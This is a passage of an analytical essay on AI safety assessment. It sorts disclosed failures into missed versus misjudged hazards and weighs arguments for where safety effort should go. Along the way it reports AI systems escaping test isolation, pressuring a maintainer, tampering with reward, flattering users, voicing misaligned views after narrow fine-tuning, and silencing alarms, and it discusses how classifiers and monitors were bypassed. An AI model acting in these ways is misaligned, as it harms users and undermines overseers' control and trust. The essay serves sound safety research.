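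Earlier research had hinted at this hazard. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a little extra training, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's refusals. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found that models trained on mild forms of cheating occasionally tampered with their own reward. So by early 2025 many people listed damage to a model's safety from extra training as a hazard. An engineer assessing that hazard would probably have checked whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Betley's team found that their model often did, so it could have largely passed the check while telling other users that humans should be enslaved.

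This is a generation failure, but the procedure also requires a decision that a correct view would have changed, and no published safety case is known to have relied on this point. The natural candidate is a developer's decision about which flawed examples are safe to train on. That decision matters because, as Anthropic researchers showed in November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more broadly misaligned. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the broader misalignment.

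The earlier hints suggest that someone could have thought of the idea, and the experiment needed few resources. Betley's team came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Nobody had a reason to ask a model trained on bad code for its opinions about humanity, though a deliberate search might have found the effect sooner.

### A disagreement about a listed risk

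METR's disputes with Anthropic over automated research are different because nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic's February risk report rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

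Anthropic's argument was weak, but METR nevertheless agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A correct view would therefore not have changed the rating, so by question 1 there was no failure of either kind.

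One of METR's criticisms is that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI greatly accelerates AI research before it can do all of that research. This resembles a missed hazard, but the February report's description of the threat includes research that "rapidly accelerates progress in technical fields". Anthropic had therefore identified the danger, but its argument addressed only the most extreme form. If partial automation leads to a catastrophe that the report rated as very unlikely, that will probably count as an evaluation failure.

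By the summer the disagreement had narrowed to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was significant but not yet twofold. METR estimated it at about 1.9 times, close enough that it might already have passed twofold. Adding more hazards to the list would not settle which of them is right.

### Counting the errors

The table gives each case at the grain that the procedure requires.

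| Case | What the assessors assumed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | Classifiers covered everyone who needed watching | Generation |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The tests had no internet access | Mixed |
| AISI's hacking test | Internet access was still an acceptable risk | Evaluation |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The isolation would hold | Evaluation |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Good scores outweighed the testers' unease | Evaluation |
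| Emergent misalignment | Narrow bad training has narrow effects | Generation |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research too little to be dangerous | None shown so far |

That makes three evaluation failures, two generation failures, one mixed case and one open dispute. Five clear cases split three to two give almost no indication of which error is more common. The cases are also not independent, because three of them come from hacking tests in which people trusted the test environment or the model too much. If those three count as one episode, the other cases include two generation failures and one evaluation failure.

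How many failures fall into each category also depends entirely on how specifically the hazards are described. If they are described broadly, all six failures are evaluation failures. "Somebody uses Claude to make a biological weapon" was certainly on Anthropic's list, so the company's mistake was to overestimate how much its classifiers would catch. "Extra training damages safety" was on the list too. If the hazards are described in enough detail, all six are generation failures. OpenAI had not listed the particular flaw through which its models escaped, and AISI had not listed an agent that pressures a maintainer. OpenAI also had not foreseen that rewarding the model for users' approval would weaken the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

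The table uses the middle level, which requires judgement, and its classification of the contractor case is the least certain. A reviewer who thinks any competent engineer would have checked whether the classifiers covered all traffic would move that case to the evaluation column, making the count four to one.

The disclosed cases are also not a random sample of what has gone wrong. Three of the seven concern Anthropic's own assessments, and its model caused most of the trouble in AISI's test. This may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. One disclosure can also lead to others, as when OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's search. A company that never searches its records will have little to disclose, even if they contain many incidents.

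Even a forthcoming company chooses what to publish. Anthropic removed one incident from the August report entirely. In its review of the draft, Claude judged that incident among the most informative about alignment and thought Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much the report revealed, assuming Anthropic had not quietly left out the worst. The company also publishes minor cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of them, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It withholds the organisations' names and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. An outsider would have little information with which to classify those cases.

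Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. A security alert exposed the AISI incident, and GPT-4o's users complained in public. Poisoned training data or slightly careless safety research would trigger neither, so failures in the slowest of Anthropic's eight pathways could be missing from the table. It is hard to guess whether this biases the table toward missed or misjudged hazards. Companies may prefer to disclose hazards that nobody foresaw, because admitting that somebody had seen the danger is more embarrassing and invites lawsuits. But unforeseen hazards are also harder to find, because nobody is searching the transcripts for them.

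## Arguments that one error matters more than the other

Seven disclosed cases are too few to show which error is more common, and even a much larger set would come from weaker models than the ones people fear most. Researchers who think one error deserves more attention therefore rely mainly on general arguments. Few use the terms "generation failure" and "evaluation failure", but it is usually clear which error they mean.

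### The case for worrying about missed hazards

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) judge the safety frameworks of five AI developers by comparing the developers' task to crossing a minefield. People crossing one have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones they still can't detect. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. They think the developers do best at avoiding mines they can detect, and that plans for the undetectable ones are "largely absent".

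One premise of the argument that missed hazards matter more is that new capabilities bring unprecedented failures. A model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that has crossed one of the developer's listed danger thresholds has plausibly crossed others that nobody listed. Safeguards for the listed dangers may not help against the unlisted ones. People have underestimated models before. When researchers started prompting models to reason step by step, the models showed abilities that people thought they lacked.

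However, a new ability can still do harm by a familiar route, which limits on access can block. An agent that can open only one folder can't do much damage elsewhere, however ingenious it becomes. But these limits don't help when the harm comes from the work people asked for. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, and the person publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, although the AI would have said yes.

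Wentworth also gives a reason to think that most of the remaining danger comes from hazards nobody has listed. Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and they need little urging because customers complain and companies want to sell things. If a disaster happens anyway, it will probably come from a problem that nobody could see.

A commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees and a partial fix might be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems with or without safety researchers, so extra research on them adds little. This reply is about where additional effort helps most, so it could be true even if misjudged hazards cause most of the harm. It is also more convincing for faults that annoy customers than for safeguards that cost money and don't please anyone. For example,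 the Nimrod's owners kept flying it despite a long record of fuel leaks.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) defended frameworks in which developers tie their precautions to what their models can do. In a forum debate about it, one commenter made a related argument that solving every known problem is not enough for safety, because "We're training on the test set". Mowshowitz later raised the same objection to Anthropic's eight pathways. The commenter also wondered about keeping some known problems secret from the designers of safety measures. If the measures solved those problems too, there would be more reason to trust them against unknown problems.

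Another participant agreed that unknown dangers are a valid concern but thought them too vague to persuade governments or developers to act, whereas specific commitments at least let people discuss whether particular precautions are sufficient. The first commenter agreed that such commitments were better than nothing, but expected them to make people overconfident, and expected regulators to adapt only to dangers for which they had concrete new evidence. Both can be right, since a danger can be real but too vague to base a rule on.

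The last premise is that a capable adversary looks for the gaps. Collman and colleagues write that covering 99% of the possible attacks can mean defending successfully only 1% of the time against a system optimised to exploit the gaps. If a building has 100 doors and the owner has locked 99, a burglar who picks one door at random gets in 1% of the time, but a burglar who tries them all always gets in.

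Trying many attacks takes time and attracts attention, so an adversary might be caught before one succeeds. But that helps only if monitors recognise what the adversary is doing, and a clever adversary may work out which attack will succeed without trying the others. A bigger difficulty for the argument that adversaries make missed hazards matter more is that an adversary could equally well exploit a listed hazard whose safeguards are weaker than the developer believes. Adversaries therefore give developers a reason to look for both missed and misjudged hazards. They are a reason to prioritise open search for missed hazards only if unlisted hazards are usually easier to exploit than listed ones, which is likely but not certain.

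### The case for worrying about misjudged hazards

Many of the failures seen so far were of kinds people had already described. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's hacking incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards. Wentworth also warned in the essay that training models on human approval would favour faults that people overlook. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o more than two years later.

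Defenders of the other position can reply that almost any failure looks familiar when described broadly enough, which is the grain problem again. The record also omits failures that nobody has noticed. A fair test is whether the earlier description would have led somebody to run the right experiment. The early descriptions of sycophancy pass this test, but those of recklessness pass only in part, since they did not lead anyone to test for its worst form.

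A company can leave a hazard off its own list even when the hazard is on a public one. This is still a generation failure, though an afternoon's reading could have prevented it. The AI Risk Repository alone has hundreds of entries, more than a safety team could examine properly before a release. The length of such lists might suggest that the team's main problem is deciding which hazards matter, but the lists also show that some missed hazards are quick to find, which is a reason to spend a little time looking for them.

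Commercial pressure is probably the best argument on this side. Collman and colleagues say that developers face "intense competitive pressure" to avoid honest assessments of total risk. One of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company promised a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat posed substantial risk. The policy also listed highly persuasive models as a possible danger, but Anthropic left them out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues present this as a gap in coverage, but by the definitions used here it is an exclusion by scope, and so a possible evaluation failure.

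AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that someone whose task is to show that a model is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. He thinks the company would probably proceed even if the writer failed, and would want the document to make it look good. He also calls current safety policies "extremely weak and vague", and that vagueness leaves writers plenty of room to interpret them conveniently.

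Thresholds give companies even more leeway. Collman and colleagues complain that developers treat a model's test results as its actual abilities, even though a test shows only the least the model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for automated AI research are getting harder to measure, and that METR and Anthropic already disagree about how close Anthropic's models had come to an early warning threshold.

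However, the same pressure can discourage people from searching. Greenblatt acknowledges that companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them, and a manager can cancel an open search more quietly than they can suppress a written warning. Someone who worries more about misjudgement could answer that outsiders can do part of the searching, as Betley's team did when it found emergent misalignment without working at a frontier developer. Outsiders have a much harder time correcting a company's estimate of a listed danger if the evidence is internal.

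Christiano comes closest to stating the evaluation position outright. He expects strong signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before a catastrophe, and thinks very good policies, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. In the discussion under his post, he said he worried mainly about implementation, because managing risks is extremely difficult even after they appear and "almost all of the risk comes from our failure to do ...".

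Another participant thought the tenfold figure far too high, partly because some developers would make mistakes in their tests. Christiano replied that if the leading developers had already stopped because of safety concerns, any company claiming to have solved the problem would face extreme scrutiny. His argument depends on warning signs arriving early enough for developers to add most unlisted hazards to the list before those hazards cause a catastrophe. If some hazards give no warning, he has to rely on luck or on precautions that work without it. Some of the failures he fears also involve neither missed nor misjudged hazards, since a company can estimate a danger correctly and still go ahead because its rivals are doing so.

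### Cotra's proposal for outside investigators

An auditor who checks a company's safety claims one by one relies on the company to have made claims about the right things. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, making them precise enough to test, and looking for creative ways to get evidence.

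She thinks verifying claims is valuable but premature. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on an alignment test may only show that the model learned during training to do well on such tests.

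In the case of the contractor platforms, for example, an auditor checking the claim "our classifiers catch dangerous requests" would send dangerous requests to the classifiers and count how many got through. An investigator would have been responsible for coming up with questions such as whether some conversations never reached the classifiers, though they might not have thought of that one.

Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which they rarely learn about through private channels. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the argument. Readers could tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one.

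One objection is that this shifts the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a company seems free to continue if others must show that its model is dangerous, but not if it must show that the model is safe. Greenblatt raises this objection to his own similar proposal, that companies publish the evidence for and against risk instead of concentrating on a safety case. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects that insisting on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that a bad safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. He would still have companies try to write one and let critics attack it in the risk report.

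Access is a more practical obstacle. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed for METR, had only the company's own report to work from. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Such access can help before anyone writes a report. Anthropic, for example, came across its fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

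Publishing the evidence has proved harder. METR could freely share the overall conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR described the missing evidence as well as it could, and added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most like to check. Cotra had accepted in advance that redactions would be necessary, and her own team had not published the prompts behind its Hugging Face report.

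### Where the next hour of work should go

A safety team can decide what to do next without settling which error is worse in general. It can compare how much risk an hour spent looking for missed hazards is likely to uncover with how much an hour spent rechecking already assessed hazards is likely to uncover.

Take the company with the bug-fixing agent again. Suppose the hazards missing from its table pose a total risk of 2% a year, and that an hour of open search has a 1% chance of finding any given one of them. The expected risk found in an hour is

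2 × 0.01 = 0.02 percentage points.

The alternative is to test the human reviewers. The table says they miss one security hole in 100, which makes the yearly risk from security holes 0.5%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they really miss one in ten. The risk would then be 5%, so the table would be 4.5 points too low. The team could plant 22 security holes and see what the reviewers catch, which would take ten hours. Reviewers who miss one in ten would have a 90% chance of missing at least one of the 22. The expected risk corrected per hour is

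0.20 × 4.5 × 0.90 / 10 = 0.081 percentage points.

The test is about four times as valuable as the search, but modest changes to the inputs make the search more valuable. Even good reviewers would miss at least one hole in about a fifth of such tests, so a single miss should lead to a longer test before a new estimate.

| Assumptions | Open search, points per hour | Testing the reviewers, points per hour | Better use of the hour |
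|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.020 | 0.081 | Test |
| Unlisted hazards pose a 10% risk | 0.100 | 0.081 | Search |
| A fresh expert team has a 5% chance per hour of finding each hazard | 0.100 | 0.081 | Search |
| Earlier tests have cut the chance of bad reviewers to 4% | 0.020 | 0.016 | Search |
| Unlisted hazards pose a 10% risk, but each hour of search creates four hours of checking | 0.020 | 0.081 | Test |

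If the other figures stay the same, search is the better choice once the unlisted risk exceeds 8.1%. The risk may well be higher than that for a new kind of system, and is probably lower for an old one with untested safeguards. The last row matters for AI because open searches produce many odd transcripts, and somebody has to work out which are dangerous.

The best choice also changes as the work proceeds. After testing the reviewers, the team might consider testing the filter that should stop the agent from leaking records. In the table, the filter fails one time in 50. If there is a 10% chance that it actually fails one time in ten, the possible error is 1.6 points, and a similar ten-hour test would correct about 0.014 points per hour. Open search is now the better choice, at 0.020 points per hour. But each hour of search leaves slightly less to find, and after about 33 hours its expected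 yield drops below that of the filter test. A sensible team would therefore test the reviewers, search for most of a week, and then test the filter.

The weak point of the model is its 2% figure for unlisted risk. The team can get evidence about its reviewers by planting holes, and about its searchers by planting other flaws, but nobody can measure the unlisted risk directly, and neither NASA's ratios nor the Good-Turing estimate can substitute for a measurement. The uncertainty is worse for a frontier developer, since one unlisted catastrophe could outweigh every ordinary incident in the table. Someone who agrees with MIRI will estimate a high unlisted risk and search for missed hazards, while someone who agrees with Christiano will estimate a lower one and test.

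### Measures that do not need a complete list

Some precautions help against both missed and misjudged hazards. Engineers who do not know what will go wrong can still leave a safety margin. Collman and colleagues point out that nuclear plants have so many redundant protections that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. An AI developer could give its agents fewer permissions than seem safe, or add safeguards well before a model's test results reach the level considered dangerous.

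However, a safety margin mainly helps when an expected hazard turns out to be worse than estimated. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was strong enough for a steady wind, but it still twisted apart. Similarly, a developer that doubles its protection against theft of model files is no better protected against silenced alarms.

Governments could also slow the rate at which new abilities appear. Christiano suggests that they might limit how fast the computing power used to train frontier models grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises. This could help even if nobody predicted the surprises. But abilities may not grow smoothly with computing power. Collman and colleagues raise this objection to OpenAI's 2023 plan to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. They point out that nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could unlock something dangerous.

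In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from any failure that appears quickly. Suppose the vendor of the bug-fixing agent installs an update at five companies for three months, and silenced alarms cause a serious incident at 4.5% of companies each year. Five companies for three months is 1.25 company-years, so the trial has less than a 6% chance of including such an incident. If the agent silences an alarm harmlessly nine times for each serious incident, and the companies report every case, the chance of at least one report is about 43%.

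Even a long trial can end before the harm shows. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and would have passed any laboratory test. Its harm to people's brains took decades to become clear. A staged release is also little use if the developer can't reverse it, as with the published plans for the fusion generator.

When one organisation reports an incident that surprised it, others can add the hazard to their own lists. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry separates "known" risks, which have a written plan or a manager's signature, from "unknown" risks, which the organisation did not expect, even if somebody there did. Companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to move risks from unknown to known. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 had a similar effect, since it led Anthropic to search its own records.

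But somebody has to suffer the first incident or narrowly avoid it. Collman and colleagues observe that a scorpion can kill an explorer who has never heard of scorpions. People also stop making reports if they lose out by doing so. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, and the customers are no better off.

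Finally, a company can search its records for anything anomalous without saying in advance what it expects to find, though this is harder than it sounds. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, but for only one kind of trouble, and could have missed an agent that silenced an alarm without going online.

An open search would flag whatever the reviewers could not explain, but how strange something looks is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. To the lord this looks odd, but no more threatening than a shaman's ceremony. If one adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets people see distant places, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. The obvious test is to mix the powder himself, which is dangerous. He could therefore easily reject the correct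 hypothesis even after hearing it.
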